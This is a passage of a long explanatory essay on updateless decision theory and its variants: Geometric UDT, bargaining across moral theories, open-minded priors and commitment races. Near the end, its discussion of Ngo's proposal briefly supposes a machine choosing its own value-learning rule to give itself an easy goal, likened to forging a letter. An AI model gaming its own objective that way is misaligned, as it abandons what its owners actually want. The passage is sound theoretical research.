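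Without a swap of this kind, Geometric UDT is much less sensitive than UDT to small amounts of nosiness. If k is the weight that each hypothesis gives to the other world, the machine follows the evidence under the bargain for every k up to 1. Ordinary UDT ignored the evidence at k = 0.009 when rainbows were worth a million to people who value them and the builders gave that hypothesis a probability of one per cent. The million makes no difference under the bargain, because making rainbows in puppy-world would still leave people who value puppies worse off than their fallback.

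### Rescaling a hypothesis

Suppose a designer multiplies every score under the rainbow hypothesis by ten. In the swap example, the fallback is then worth 1,000 to people who value rainbows, and the swap is worth 2,000. The swap's product of gains rises from 9,000 to 90,000, but every other policy's product also grows tenfold, so the swap still wins. Adding a constant to the scores doesn't change the result, because it cancels when the fallback is subtracted. Ordinary UDT chose the swap on the old scale, where the swap averaged 190 and always making rainbows averaged 150. On the new scale, those averages are 1,090 and 1,500, so UDT chooses always making rainbows.

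Units don't affect Geometric UDT's answer to the seed merchant's deal either. Handing over vegetables loses 2 if the owner wants vegetables and brings flowers worth 3 if the owner wants flowers. UDT's answer depends on how the vegetable and flower scales compare. Geometric UDT refuses on any scale, because the deal would leave an owner who wants vegetables worse off than the fallback.

The choice of units can still affect the bargain through the fallback. If the garden machine scores flowers at 96 and the letter is right nine times in ten, an updateful machine that maximises expected utility plants flowers whatever the letter says. If that is the fallback, an owner who wants flowers already gets the best possible result. Any change would leave that owner worse off, so an owner who wants vegetables gets nothing.

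Demski mentions another possible fallback that avoids this. In *Thompson sampling*, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its updated probabilities, and acts as if that hypothesis were correct. This requires probabilities but no exchange rate. In the garden, it leads to the right crop 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time. Following the letter does so 90 per cent of the time, which is better under both hypotheses, so the bargain moves from Thompson sampling to following the letter, whether flowers score 8 or 96. Thompson sampling is therefore a better starting point for the bargain than the fallback it replaces, even though it is a worse policy.

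### A fair prior in place of the honest one

Geometric UDT multiplies gains, but the policy it picks also maximises a weighted sum of utilities, as every Pareto-optimal policy does when the agent can randomise. The weights can serve as prior probabilities, so the agent behaves like an ordinary UDT agent with a different prior. Demski calls this the *fair* prior, and calls the one the designers believe the *honest* prior.

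When k is 0.95, for example, ordinary UDT makes rainbows everywhere if rainbow-world is given its actual probability of 50 per cent. Following the evidence has the highest expected utility if that probability is between about 46.1 and 48.6 per cent, so any value in that range can serve as the fair prior. When k is 1, only 9/19 works. All four policies then have an expected utility of about 94.7, so maximising expected utility permits following the evidence but doesn't require it. Maximising the product doesn't require it either, since tossing a coin at the start to choose between rainbows everywhere and puppies everywhere also gives scores of 100 and 90. A designer who wants the machine to learn in this case has to add a rule that keeps the fallback unless another policy beats it.

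The fair prior isn't an estimate of anything. If rainbows are worth a million and both hypotheses are completely nosy, the fair probability of rainbow-world is about 1 in 11,000, while the honest probability is 1 in 100. Choosing a different unit for rainbows would change the fair probability but not the machine's behaviour. An agent that used the fair prior to predict the weather or work out what people value would predict badly, so it needs the honest prior for those tasks and for working out the fallback.

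The agent stays consistent with expected utility theory because the bargaining happens only once, over the whole policy. The proposal takes its name from Scott Garrabrant's *geometric rationality*, in which agents maximise products more generally and break one of the theory's axioms, independence. Independence requires an agent that prefers A to B to also prefer a gamble between A and some third thing to the same gamble with B in place of A. *Unpacking geometric rationality*, a forum post that explains Garrabrant's idea, describes how an agent that breaks the axiom may accept a gamble and then, if it comes out one way, pay somebody to undo the result. To avoid this, the agent has to remember which random plan it is carrying out and stick to it. An agent that has fixed a complete policy in advance does so automatically.

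### Where the product breaks down

A commenter under Demski's essay pointed out that the formula as written has a flaw, because two losses multiply to a positive number. With the original nosy payoffs, a machine that made nothing would score 0 under both hypotheses. Its gains over the fallback would be −100 and −90, and their product is 9,000, while following the evidence has a product of 0. A machine that followed the formula literally would therefore leave the universe empty. The standard remedy, which *unpacking geometric rationality* sets out, is to discard every option that leaves any party below its fallback before multiplying. This works, and Nash's own rule already includes it.

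Opposed hypotheses are harder to deal with. The swap example could include two more hypotheses, one that people want the universe to be as bright as possible and one that they want it to be as dark as possible. If the swap doesn't affect brightness, it produces no gain under either of them, and the product is 100 × 90 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as for the fallback. Any policy that raised one of the new scores would lower the other, so every allowed policy has a product of zero. The agent is therefore indifferent between the fallback and a swap that would double two scores without lowering any others. A commenter asked whether one conflicting pair is really enough to make the method fail, and Demski agreed that it is.

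Demski expects approximate opposites to cause trouble too, so leaving only exact opposites out of the product wouldn't be enough. Halving any hypothesis's gain halves the product, whether the gain falls from 100 to 50 or from 0.002 to 0.001, so a nearly opposed pair with almost nothing to gain can still have a large effect on the result.

If the list of hypotheses is so broad that every utility function on it has an exact negative, no policy improves on any other by every utility function on the list. Demski expects this to be common when machine learning generates the candidates. He tentatively proposes requiring the policy to be Pareto-optimal only for a "winning coalition", a set of hypotheses that very probably includes human values. This would make trades possible again, but hypotheses outside the coalition would lose their guarantee, so the designers would again have to decide in advance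 which values people might hold.

The result also depends on how the designers divide the prior. Return to two parties sharing 12 units, with fallbacks of 0. If the designers list one of them twice, its factor appears twice, and its share rises from 6 to 8. Demski's variant raises each factor to the power of the hypothesis's probability:

π = argmax over c of the product over i of ( E[ u | H_i, c ] − E[ u | H_i, b ] )^P(H_i)

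Two copies with a probability of one quarter each now count as much as one hypothesis with a probability of one half, and the split goes back to 6 and 6. (A commenter objected that improbable hypotheses would get extra weight whenever gains were below 1. They don't, because measuring the gains in smaller units makes them all larger than 1 without changing which policy wins.)

The weights help less when the pieces of a split hypothesis differ. Suppose that people who value puppies are nosy with probability 0.9 and otherwise care only about their own world. If the designers treat this as a single hypothesis, the swap is worth 0.9 × 180 = 162 to people who value puppies, compared with a fallback of 90, so the machine makes the swap. If the designers list the two kinds of people separately and the machine can't tell them apart, the swap takes those who aren't nosy from 90 to 0. The machine must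 then reject the swap, however unlikely it is that people aren't nosy. Dividing hypotheses more finely protects more of the values that people might have but rules out more trades.

### Bargaining between moral theories

Philosophers have applied the same method to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) give each theory a factor in the product and weight it by the person's confidence in that theory, as in Demski's variant. The fallback is harder to choose, because there is no fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree. They consider doing nothing, giving each theory its worst available score, and a lottery in which each theory's chance of dictating the choice equals its probability. A theory with little support can win outright if the fallback is bad enough for its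 better-supported rival. For a value-learning machine, an obvious candidate for the fallback is what the machine would do without the bargain.

Kaczmarek and colleagues base their fallback on property rights. Suppose Jane is giving away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Each theory starts with a share of her money equal to her confidence in it. Neither theory's representative has anything to offer the other, so Jane splits her donations in those proportions. Some large donors already do something similar.

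In another case, one theory favours funding fertility treatment and the other favours funding contraception. Jane gives each a probability of one half. If f, c and m are the proportions of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets, the theories score the result as

10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m

Spending half on fertility and half on contraception scores 0 under both theories, because the two projects cancel out. Spending everything on malaria nets scores 3 under both. Both representatives would accept that contract, and no other division of the money gives a larger product of the two scores than 3 × 3 = 9.

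Giving each theory a share of the money proportional to its probability differs from giving it a proportional chance of deciding how all the money is spent. In the earlier working paper *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd considers a donor who gives a probability of 60 per cent to a theory that favours global health and 40 per cent to one that favours future generations. If each theory values every dollar equally, Nash bargaining with the lottery as the fallback also divides the money 60 to 40. But suppose the health theory is risk-averse and values a share h of the money at the square root of h. Under that theory, a 60 per cent chance of everything is worth only 0.6, while a guaranteed 60 per cent share is worth about 0.77. Its representative would accept less than 60 per cent to avoid the lottery, and the weighted product is largest when health gets about 50 per cent.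 If the representative instead starts out owning 60 per cent of the money, it has no reason to give any of it up.

A machine could instead use proportional shares as the fallback, making rainbows with a part of the universe equal to the prior probability of rainbow-world and puppies with the rest. This shows how much the outcome depends on Demski's fallback being updateful. If k is 0.95 and the two hypotheses are equally likely, half of each in both worlds is worth 97.5 to people who value rainbows and 87.75 to people who value puppies. Following the evidence is worth 100 and 90, so the parties would agree to it even though the fallback ignores the evidence. But if rainbow-world has a prior probability of only 0.2, the shares are worth 39 and 140.4. Following the evidence would leave people who value puppies about 50 worse off, so the parties wouldn't agree to it. Even a machine that knew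 for certain it was in rainbow-world would make rainbows with only about 40 per cent of the universe. Under an updateful fallback, the share of rainbows grows as evidence for rainbow-world comes in, however unlikely that world was at first, so people there get only rainbows.

Shares also make no sense for choices that can't be divided. In one of Kaczmarek and colleagues' examples, floodwater threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. There is time to block one shaft, and partly blocking both would kill all the animals. Leaving both open would save six giraffes and twelve canaries. One moral view counts every animal equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe.

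| Choice | All animals count equally | A canary counts a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Leave both shafts open | 18 | 9 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Here each view gets a chance in a lottery instead of a share. An even lottery between the first two choices is worth 15 under one view and 7.5 under the other. Leaving both shafts open is worth 18 and 9, so the parties agree to that instead of holding the lottery. (Kaczmarek and colleagues give 16 and 8 instead of 18 and 9, which doesn't fit their numbers of animals, but the parties would agree either way.) The lottery is the same kind of fallback as Thompson sampling, but with no evidence to update on.

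When the views have nothing to trade, the agent follows the lottery. Someone who is 10 per cent sure that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two strangers would push him with a probability of 10 per cent. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether this is acceptable. One alternative they offer is to do whatever the lottery would most probably select, which here means leaving the man alone.

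### One decision or all of them

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt worry most about how many decisions a bargain should cover. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give a fixed sum either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people nearby. She is evenly split between utilitarianism and common-sense morality.

| Jenny's choices | Utilitarian score | Common-sense score |
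|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If she bargains over each decision separately, the theories are directly opposed both times, and the product is largest when she tosses a fair coin. Two coin tosses give an average of 0 under both theories. If she bargains over both decisions together, she can trade one against the other. She follows common-sense morality about killing, which matters most under that theory, and utilitarianism about the money, and the result is 9 under both.

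The fault resembles UDT 1.0's failure with the two buttons, where it missed the best combination by choosing one response at a time. Geometric UDT makes a single bargain over the whole policy, so it finds every trade of this kind. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that nobody can carry out the largest possible bargain in practice, and that any smaller one seems arbitrary. Maximising expected utility doesn't have this problem, as long as every theory treats the decisions as independent.

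Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a bargain should cover whatever plans the person can decide on at that moment. Jenny should settle both questions at once because she can easily do so, but she needn't try to plan the rest of her life, since she can't decide on such a plan now. This rule is sensible for people, but in a machine it would make the treatment of each possible goal depend on how far ahead the machine can plan, which has nothing to do with what its owner values.

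Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other objection concerns caution. Maximising the weighted product is the same as maximising

sum over i of P(H_i) × log( E[ u | H_i, c ] − E[ u | H_i, b ] )

Because the logarithm flattens out as gains grow, the rule avoids policies that do very badly under one theory. But the expectation is inside the logarithm, so the rule doesn't penalize ordinary chance. If a donor wants to divide a budget between reducing poverty and helping animals, and both theories value each dollar equally, the rule ranks a weighted coin toss for the whole budget as highly as a split. People who want to split their donations probably wouldn't accept the coin toss instead. Having the expectation inside the logarithm is also why following the evidence ties with tossing a coin when both hypotheses are completely nosy.

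The 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one way of putting the theories on a common scale and averaging. The published version (2024) leaves the question open. The paper's doubts about coin tosses also apply to Geometric UDT, but its worry about separate decisions mainly affects approximations of Geometric UDT. Designers who can't compute a complete policy would have to split the problem into smaller ones and have the goals bargain over each separately, and each split would lose possible trades between those problems.

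### Which facts are parties to the bargain?

Geometric UDT treats each hypothesis about what people value as a party to the bargain, but a designer could do the same with hypotheses about any other fact. In counterfactual mugging, the agent could treat "heads" and "tails" as two parties, with the updateful choice, refusing to pay, as the fallback. A policy of paying gains the tails party $100 but leaves the heads party $10 worse off than the fallback, so the agent refuses. If the agent instead treats the coin as ordinary uncertainty within one hypothesis, there is a single party, which gains $45 on average from a policy of paying, so the agent pays.

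In a later essay, Demski generalizes this. Some facts are *moral facts*, which bear on what the agent should care about. They divide the possible worlds into groups, and the agent's policy must be Pareto-optimal across the groups. If the agent has no uncertainty about moral facts, all worlds are in one group and the agent is fully updateless. If every fact is a moral fact, each world is its own group, and Demski describes the agent as fully updateful. Most agents would be in between. They would be updateless about coins and practice flips, for example, but wouldn't sacrifice what people turn out to value for what people might have valued.

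Demski arrives at this by asking what makes a series of decisions the work of one agent. He answers that the decisions serve a shared purpose and don't undermine each other. If the agent is still learning its goal, the shared purpose can be a question about what to care about, even if the agent's beliefs about the answer change between decisions. On this view, an agent that refuses to pay Omega isn't necessarily making a mistake. It may care about money only in the world it is actually in, so its uncertainty about how the coin landed was part of its uncertainty about what to value.

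Demski says the picture isn't fully worked out, and the updateful end of the scale needs more work. Suppose that Omega asks for $10 whichever way the coin lands, and also pays the agent $100 if it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Always paying earns a net $90 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Both groups gain from this policy even if the coin is a moral fact, so a Pareto-optimal agent pays. An updateful agent that treats its two responses as separate choices still refuses, because paying the $10 it is asked for never brings in the $100.

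## Should the agent's starting beliefs and values stay open to revision?

Geometric UDT settles its bargain once, using the agent's starting beliefs. Those beliefs may be poor, since the agent forms them before it has seen anything. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), published about a year before Geometric UDT, argues that an updateless agent should sometimes be able to change its prior.

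The essay opens with a counterfactual mugging that repeats forever. Omega tosses a fair coin once. If it lands on the unlucky side, Omega asks the agent for $100 every week. If it lands on the lucky side, Omega brings the agent $10,000 in every week for which a simulation shows that the agent would have paid. The coin lands on the unlucky side, and Omega says so at each visit.

Judged in advance, paying has an expected value of $4,950 each week, as in Nesov's original version. Apart from discounting, which keeps the total finite, this value never changes, so UDT pays forever. After two years it has paid $10,400 and received nothing. Demski expects many readers who would pay cheerfully at first to feel foolish by the hundredth week. Readers who don't can imagine that Omega uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin, so that the lucky branch was never possible.

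Several commenters weren't persuaded. One thought the story was equivalent to Omega visiting once and asking for a recurring payment, which is correct if the agent values every dollar equally. Demski later agreed that the example mainly persuades people who already share his intuition. His second example works better because it doesn't depend on anyone getting tired of paying.

### Lizard World

People who say that UDT pays Omega assume that the agent's prior matches the story. A real agent would have to learn about Omega from experience, so it would need a prior broad enough to cover many kinds of world. For it to still pay, nothing else in that prior could affect the decision, which Demski finds hard to believe.

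Suppose the agent's prior gave probability one half to Earth and one half to Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake and richly reward any agent whose policy matches an updateful agent's. That policy includes refusing Omega on Earth. If the reward is large enough, a UDT agent on Earth refuses, even though it can see that it isn't in Lizard World.

Let q be the prior probability of Lizard World and L the lizards' reward in dollars, and let Omega visit only once. The agent refuses when

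q × L > (1 − q) × 4,950

If q is one half, any reward above $4,950 is enough. If q is one in a million, the lizards have to offer about $5 billion. Nothing the agent sees on Earth changes q in this formula. The same reasoning applies to any behaviour the lizards might reward, not just updateful behaviour. If they rewarded agents that never plant flowers, a garden machine with this prior would grow none, whatever its owner wanted.

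One commenter objected that ordinary Bayesian agents have the same problem. If an agent started out fairly confident that a God who otherwise never intervenes would reward it after death for not eating apples, it would avoid apples all its life. A reasonable prior would presumably solve the problem in both cases.

Demski replied that UDT has this problem and a worse one. An updateful agent has three defences against hypotheses about heaven and hell: the hypotheses make predictions that evidence can count against, a prior that favours simplicity may give them little weight, and designers can correct the agent's estimates of what its actions are worth. These defences don't help much with Lizard World. UDT uses only the prior probability, which evidence doesn't change. Favouring simplicity doesn't especially count against other worlds, and correcting the agent's estimates on Earth doesn't change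 the weight it gives the lizards.

The commenter's apple example is a good one because the first defence fails there too. The hypothesis of a God who leaves no traces predicts the same observations as the hypothesis of no God. But an updateful agent is vulnerable only to hypotheses that its evidence leaves open, while a UDT agent is also vulnerable to those that its evidence has refuted. Demski grants that simplicity gives UDT some protection. A hypothesis about lizards who care about Earth has to specify Earth, which makes it more complicated. A hypothesis about lizards who reward good conduct across many worlds avoids this, but if utility is bounded, less of their reward may depend on what the agent does on Earth.

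Another commenter noted that for every Lizard World there may be an Anti-Lizard World that punishes the same behaviour. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, but he doubts that everything cancels. A small imbalance is enough to make refusing Omega the better policy. Suppose Lizard World has a probability of 1 per cent and gives $10 million for refusing Omega, while Anti-Lizard World has a probability of 0.9 per cent and gives $10 million for paying. Refusing then gains 0.001 × $10 million = $10,000 on balance from these two worlds, while paying is worth 0.981 × $4,950, or about $4,856, in the remaining cases.

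A designer might try to remove such worlds by hand. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy considers an "atheist prior" that would rule out the hypothesis that somebody is simulating the agent's world, but warns that it might be very difficult to build.

### Two conditions for learning

Demski proposes two conditions that an agent could meet to learn what world it is in. Let P₀ be the prior, and let Pₙ be what the prior becomes after the agent updates on n observations.

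*Learning-UDT* requires that for every n there is a time after which all of the agent's decisions maximise expected utility under Pₙ. This includes P₀, so the agent's decisions must eventually be optimal under both its original prior and each updated version. This is possible only if the same decisions eventually become optimal under both.

*Eventual Learning* requires the agent at each time t to follow UDT using P_f(t) as its prior, where f(t) grows without limit. This prior may lag far behind the agent's evidence, but it eventually takes every observation into account.

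Suppose an agent's working prior always lags a year behind what it has learned. In the repeated mugging, the agent pays for 52 weeks, a total of $5,200, and then stops for good because its prior now includes the result of the toss. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the same agent would keep paying, because its prior would never include the latest toss. The prior would have to include how Omega works, so the agent needs to have met Omega before. Demski wants both behaviors, but the definition of Eventual Learning doesn't guarantee them, since an agent with no lag also satisfies it and is updateful.

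Eventual Learning gives up consistency with the original prior. Under P₀, each further week of paying is worth another $4,950, so the agent initially prefers to be a version of itself that never stops paying. The essay's imaginary opponent says that such an agent has a reason to rewrite itself. Demski answered in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT would leave itself unchanged either, although he and colleagues have since sketched such results for several versions of UDT.

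Learning-UDT keeps that consistency but restricts the prior. In the repeated mugging, P₀ recommends paying forever and P₁ recommends refusing forever, so no agent can meet the condition. An agent can meet it only if its prior gives no important role to worlds where one branch depends on another forever. The opponent says this amounts to advising people to be delusional, unless Demski can explain why reality contains no such dependence.

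Demski admits that reality doesn't forbid links between branches, but offers two partial defences of assuming a limit on them. First, theorists who study learning often assume that the world contains no traps, meaning mistakes that nobody can undo, because exploring a world with deadly traps may not be rational. A limit on links between branches could be a similar assumption. Second, a finite agent can only believe in finitely many specific links at a time, so limited computing power might impose some limit anyway. Whether a prior can be rich enough to learn from and still let plain UDT meet either condition is an open problem.

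Bargaining can also lead an agent to pay only some of the time. In one example from the essay, the agent has $500 and Omega will visit five times. The agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches.

| Visits at which the agent pays | Wealth in the lucky branch | Wealth in the unlucky branch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
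| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays two of the five times, whereas an agent maximizing expected utility would pay every time. Demski calls the analysis a toy, and the result depends on a fallback of $0 in each branch. If the fallback is instead the $500 that each branch keeps when the agent refuses, the agent never pays, as in the bargain between heads and tails over a single visit.

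### Not knowing which prior to use

The best argument against leaving an agent's prior open to revision is that the agent must trust its prior, since that is the most accurate description of the world it can give. The philosopher Ben Levinstein has shown that when an agent rates possible beliefs by how well it expects to decide with them, it tends to rate its own highest.

Demski replies that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write out in full. Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers, because he has seen more, without knowing what they are. The LessWrong post *Reflective Bayesianism* gives the example of a task that involves factoring large numbers. An agent that doesn't know the factors can still trust a probability distribution defined by running an accurate factoring program over its own.

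The opponent can reply that if Alice trusts Bob and learns that he gives something a probability of 70 per cent, she will do the same by ordinary updating, so she doesn't need to change her prior. Demski objects that Alice's prior would need room for every way Bob's beliefs might turn out, and his prior may be as large as hers. This is a fair point about limited agents, but UDT could still be the ideal that they approximate, which Demski doesn't want to concede.

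Demski's main argument is a thought experiment in which designers have found the correct human utility function and can build a working UDT agent, so they only have to choose its prior. If the prior is too broad, the agent will make sacrifices for worlds that nobody believes in. If it contains too much information, the agent will turn down gambles that people would have endorsed in advance. Demski's opponent therefore recommends using exactly the prior that people have. But people can't write that prior down. Suppose they have narrowed it to two candidates, A and B, and the agent will be able to tell which is right. If acting on an even mixture would be catastrophic by A's standards, people should want the agent to update on which prior is theirs. The opponent agrees, and Demski replies that this is his own theory.

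Updating on which prior is right makes a difference in the Lizard World example. Suppose prior A gives Lizard World a probability of zero, prior B gives it 20 per cent, and the lizards pay $100,000 for a policy they like. The two priors are equally likely to be right, and on Earth the machine soon learns which one is. The table gives the value of each policy in dollars under the even mixture of the two priors.

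| What the machine does on Earth | Lizards require it to refuse Omega in every case | Lizards require it to refuse only where B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay Omega | 4,455 | 4,455 |
| Pay only if A is right | 2,475 | 12,475 |
| Pay only if B is right | 1,980 | 1,980 |
| Always refuse | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the last column, plain UDT learns which prior is right and acts on it. In the middle column, it always refuses, so if A is right, it gives up a game worth $4,950 to please lizards that nobody believes in. The lizards have the same effect as a nosy value hypothesis. In both columns, a machine that updates only on which prior is right pays Omega if A is right and refuses if B is right, while remaining updateless about Omega's coin.

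Demski thinks that people, like this machine, are still working out which prior to use. He describes the question as which beliefs people *endorse* on reflection, not which they happen to have. He accepts that this makes some priors more correct than others by a standard beyond accuracy. One commenter replied that finding the right prior is a job for philosophy and has little to do with learning. Demski agreed that their views may be close. But a machine that has to do the philosophy itself still needs a rule for using the answer.

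### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

An agent may also give a hypothesis no probability because it never thought of it, which leaves it with nothing to update. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, compare this to discovering a crucial rule halfway through a board game. They ask what an agent should do if it has committed to a policy and then thinks of something that would have changed its mind.

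Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two players each dare or swerve. Alice's opponent moves first and can predict her perfectly. It dares if it foresees that she will swerve in response, and swerves if it foresees that she will dare regardless. Alice gets −10 from a crash, −1 from swerving when dared, and 0 if she dares and her opponent swerves. Her best policy against this opponent is therefore always to dare.

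A reckless opponent dares whatever Alice does. Let p be her prior probability of meeting one. Always daring is worth −10p, because she crashes into the reckless opponents and the others give way. Swerving when dared is worth −1, because both kinds of opponent will dare. She should therefore swerve when dared if p is above 1/10.

Suppose Alice has never thought of reckless opponents. She plans always to dare and expects her opponent to swerve. When the opponent dares instead, it occurs to her for the first time that it might be reckless. If she is *closed-minded*, she ignores this new possibility and dares. If she is *open-minded*, she asks what probability she should have given to reckless opponents at the start, had she thought of them, and switches to the policy that would have been best given that probability.

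If p is 0.05, she keeps daring because −0.5 is better than −1, without asking how likely the opponent in front of her is to be reckless. The predictor would have swerved against that policy, so an opponent that dares must be reckless, and she crashes. Open-minded agents of this kind are still updateless, and she accepts the crash for the same reason a UDT agent pays Omega.

An opponent can exploit her open-mindedness. Suppose p is 0.2, so that she swerves once she has thought of reckless opponents. The predictor foresees that daring will make her think of them, so it dares and she loses 1. It would have given way to a closed-minded player. Macé and colleagues therefore define two versions. The first always adopts the policy that would have been best in advance under the revised prior. The second does the same unless that would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps to a policy it previously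 found acceptable. With p at 0.2, the players score as follows.

| Alice | Against the predictor | Against a reckless opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Open-minded, optimal in advance | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Open-minded, unexploitable | 0 | −10 | −2 |

Macé and colleagues show that in general no agent can be both optimal in advance and unexploitable, and they prefer optimality in advance. The table supports their preference, since the exploitable player gives up 1 in each of four games out of five but saves 9 in the fifth. The unexploitable agent does no better than a closed-minded one in this game, although the two would differ in games where nobody gains by giving the agent new ideas.

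The answer depends entirely on p, which the theory doesn't specify. If Alice treats both kinds of opponent as equally likely, p is one half and she swerves. If she considers how evolution might have given some opponents a taste for crashing, she may arrive at a much smaller p. Under one popular rule, *reverse Bayesianism*, an agent that thinks of a new hypothesis keeps the ratios between its old probabilities. But the rule doesn't determine the probability of the new hypothesis, which is the number Alice needs.

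This kind of open-mindedness also doesn't help with Lizard World by itself. An agent with a very broad prior has already thought of the lizards, so it discovers nothing that would prompt a revision. The same is true of an agent that has understood Omega's offer. To help with those cases, the agent must also be able to revise its prior when it finds better principles for setting priors. Macé and colleagues leave that extension to future work. Demski's definition in the LessWrong entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which he last edited in May 2026, is looser, covering any theory that allows some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

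### Going back to earlier values

Macé and colleagues also ask, without answering, whether agents should be open-minded about their values. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has made a proposal on this question that starts from UDT2, a later variant in which an agent facing a decision goes back to some earlier state of its beliefs. From there it briefly searches for the policy that best serves its utility function, then applies that policy to what it knows now.

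Ngo finds it suspicious that the agent goes back to its old beliefs but keeps its current utility function. If it goes back so far that it no longer knows who or where it is, it is unclear how it could know what it cares about. The earlier self could choose a policy that works for whatever utility function the agent later turns out to have. But it would then have to add up the utilities of many possible later selves, and there is no standard way to do that.

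Ngo next proposed that the earlier self choose a policy P together with a value-learning rule V, which turns what the agent later knows into a utility function. It would pick the pair for which P scores best according to V. Ngo soon withdrew this version, and the garden example suggests why. A machine that picks its own V can choose "vegetables are worth 10, whatever the letter says", which gives it an easy goal, just as forging the letter did.

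In the final version, the agent goes back to earlier preferences as well as earlier beliefs. These preferences include views about how its values should develop, and the agent chooses P and V to satisfy them. If the garden machine wanted, the evening before, to end up serving the owner's real wishes, it will choose a rule under which it trusts the nephew's letter and doesn't reward forgery. Ngo admits that it seems odd for an earlier self to tell an agent to change its utility function, but an earlier self can already tell it to change its policy, and its values had to come from somewhere.

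One commenter replied that nothing here is new. Once somebody has chosen V, its output is another observation for the agent, and ordinary UDT can treat following that output as a fixed goal. The commenter also thought that real agents form their values gradually, while their concepts and ways of planning change too. V could be as general as "run a copy of me thinking about ethics", but that would only hide this messy process inside V.

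The first part of this reply is correct about an agent that already has its V. But Ngo's proposal is about how to choose V, and the earlier preferences matter to that choice because they rule out "vegetables, whatever the letter says". They also become the new fixed point, so if they were mistaken about how values should develop, the agent has no way to find out.

A second commenter defended the original design. UDT's inventors assumed that an agent's preferences never change, and they had it return to an earlier state to preserve the preferences it had then. On that view, if its current utility function differs from the earlier one, the difference is an error it should ignore. The commenter suggested a more practical compromise, with the agent going back only a little way and making policies only for the medium term. This resembles Eventual Learning with a short lag.

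In the same discussion, Ngo describes a commitment as a part of the agent that keeps its vote but no longer learns. The harm it does depends on how often it votes stupidly and how much room it takes up. He adds, half seriously, that trauma may be evolution's way of implementing UDT. Someone who gets very angry whenever others mistreat them in a certain way is harder to mistreat, and they keep reacting that way after circumstances change.

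### Commitment against information

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on these questions, thinks no design can avoid the underlying conflict. If an agent lets its later actions depend on a piece of information, it can respond well to whatever it finds, which is the benefit Good's theorem describes. If it doesn't, it can honour deals like Omega's, and nobody can steer it by controlling what it learns. It can't get both benefits from the same piece of information in the same decision.

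Chicken shows both sides of this. A player who watches the opponent and dares only if the opponent swerves will never crash, but an opponent who knows this will dare every time. Merely thinking about what the opponent will probably do has a similar effect, because the player may come to expect a dare and swerve. Each player therefore has a reason to commit early, before thinking much, a situation called a *commitment race*. If two players with Alice's payoffs both start out more than 90 per cent sure that the other will swerve, both commit to daring and each gets −10.

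Soto argues that learning everything first and then deciding which information to use only moves the problem to that later decision. If the decision depends on all the information, others can manipulate it, and if it doesn't, the agent has fixed its response in advance and is updateless.

Yudkowsky objected that a rational agent should never have to fear information. For an updateless agent, learning means reacting to news as its past self would have wanted. It can know everything and still keep its commitments, so knowing something harms it only if another agent punishes it for knowing, which also harms the punishing agent.

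Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, and said that he had called them "scared" of information partly for illustration. His claim is that no rule settles when an agent's actions should depend on what it learns independently of the agent's beliefs. Two updateless agents with different priors may therefore reach different answers and make commitments that clash. Yudkowsky's reply works for an agent with a good prior, but it doesn't show that advanced machines will start from compatible priors. Soto knows of no convincing argument that they will, and he thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligent machines would settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

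A commenter made a similar objection to Demski's proposal. An agent that updates only on which beliefs it endorses could still meet somebody who punishes exactly that update, since which beliefs it endorses is one more fact about the world. Demski was willing to assume this doesn't happen, as long as the resulting theory still behaves fairly sensibly when it does. He added that when a decision repeats, the agent can have some of each benefit. The agent with the one-year lag does this, since it would have collected $520,000 in the lucky branch and limits its losses to $5,200 in the unlucky one. The commenter replied that in any single week the agent must still choose one benefit or the other. Both are right, and the practical question is how long the lag should be, which the theory doesn't determine.

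In a December 2025 comment on Demski's essay, Kosoy agrees that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn, and recommends keeping the prior about physics fixed while learning about logic. The physical world may contain traps, so an agent can't count on learning about it by trial and error. But mathematics has no such traps as long as computing has no side effects, and an agent with enough computing power can keep getting better at it. Kosoy expects that a condition from her theory of learning implies something like Eventual Learning, but hasn't proved it.

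Under this rule, an agent pays Omega forever if Omega used a coin, but eventually stops if Omega used a digit of π. One reader of Demski's essay had nearly the same intuition, and would pay on every coin flip but probably never on the digit. Ngo gives a reason for treating some mathematical facts differently from others. An agent could be ignorant of the millionth digit of π and otherwise unchanged. But knowing whether there are infinitely many primes is closely tied to being able to do mathematics at all, so it is unclear what Omega would be simulating if it supposed there were finitely many.

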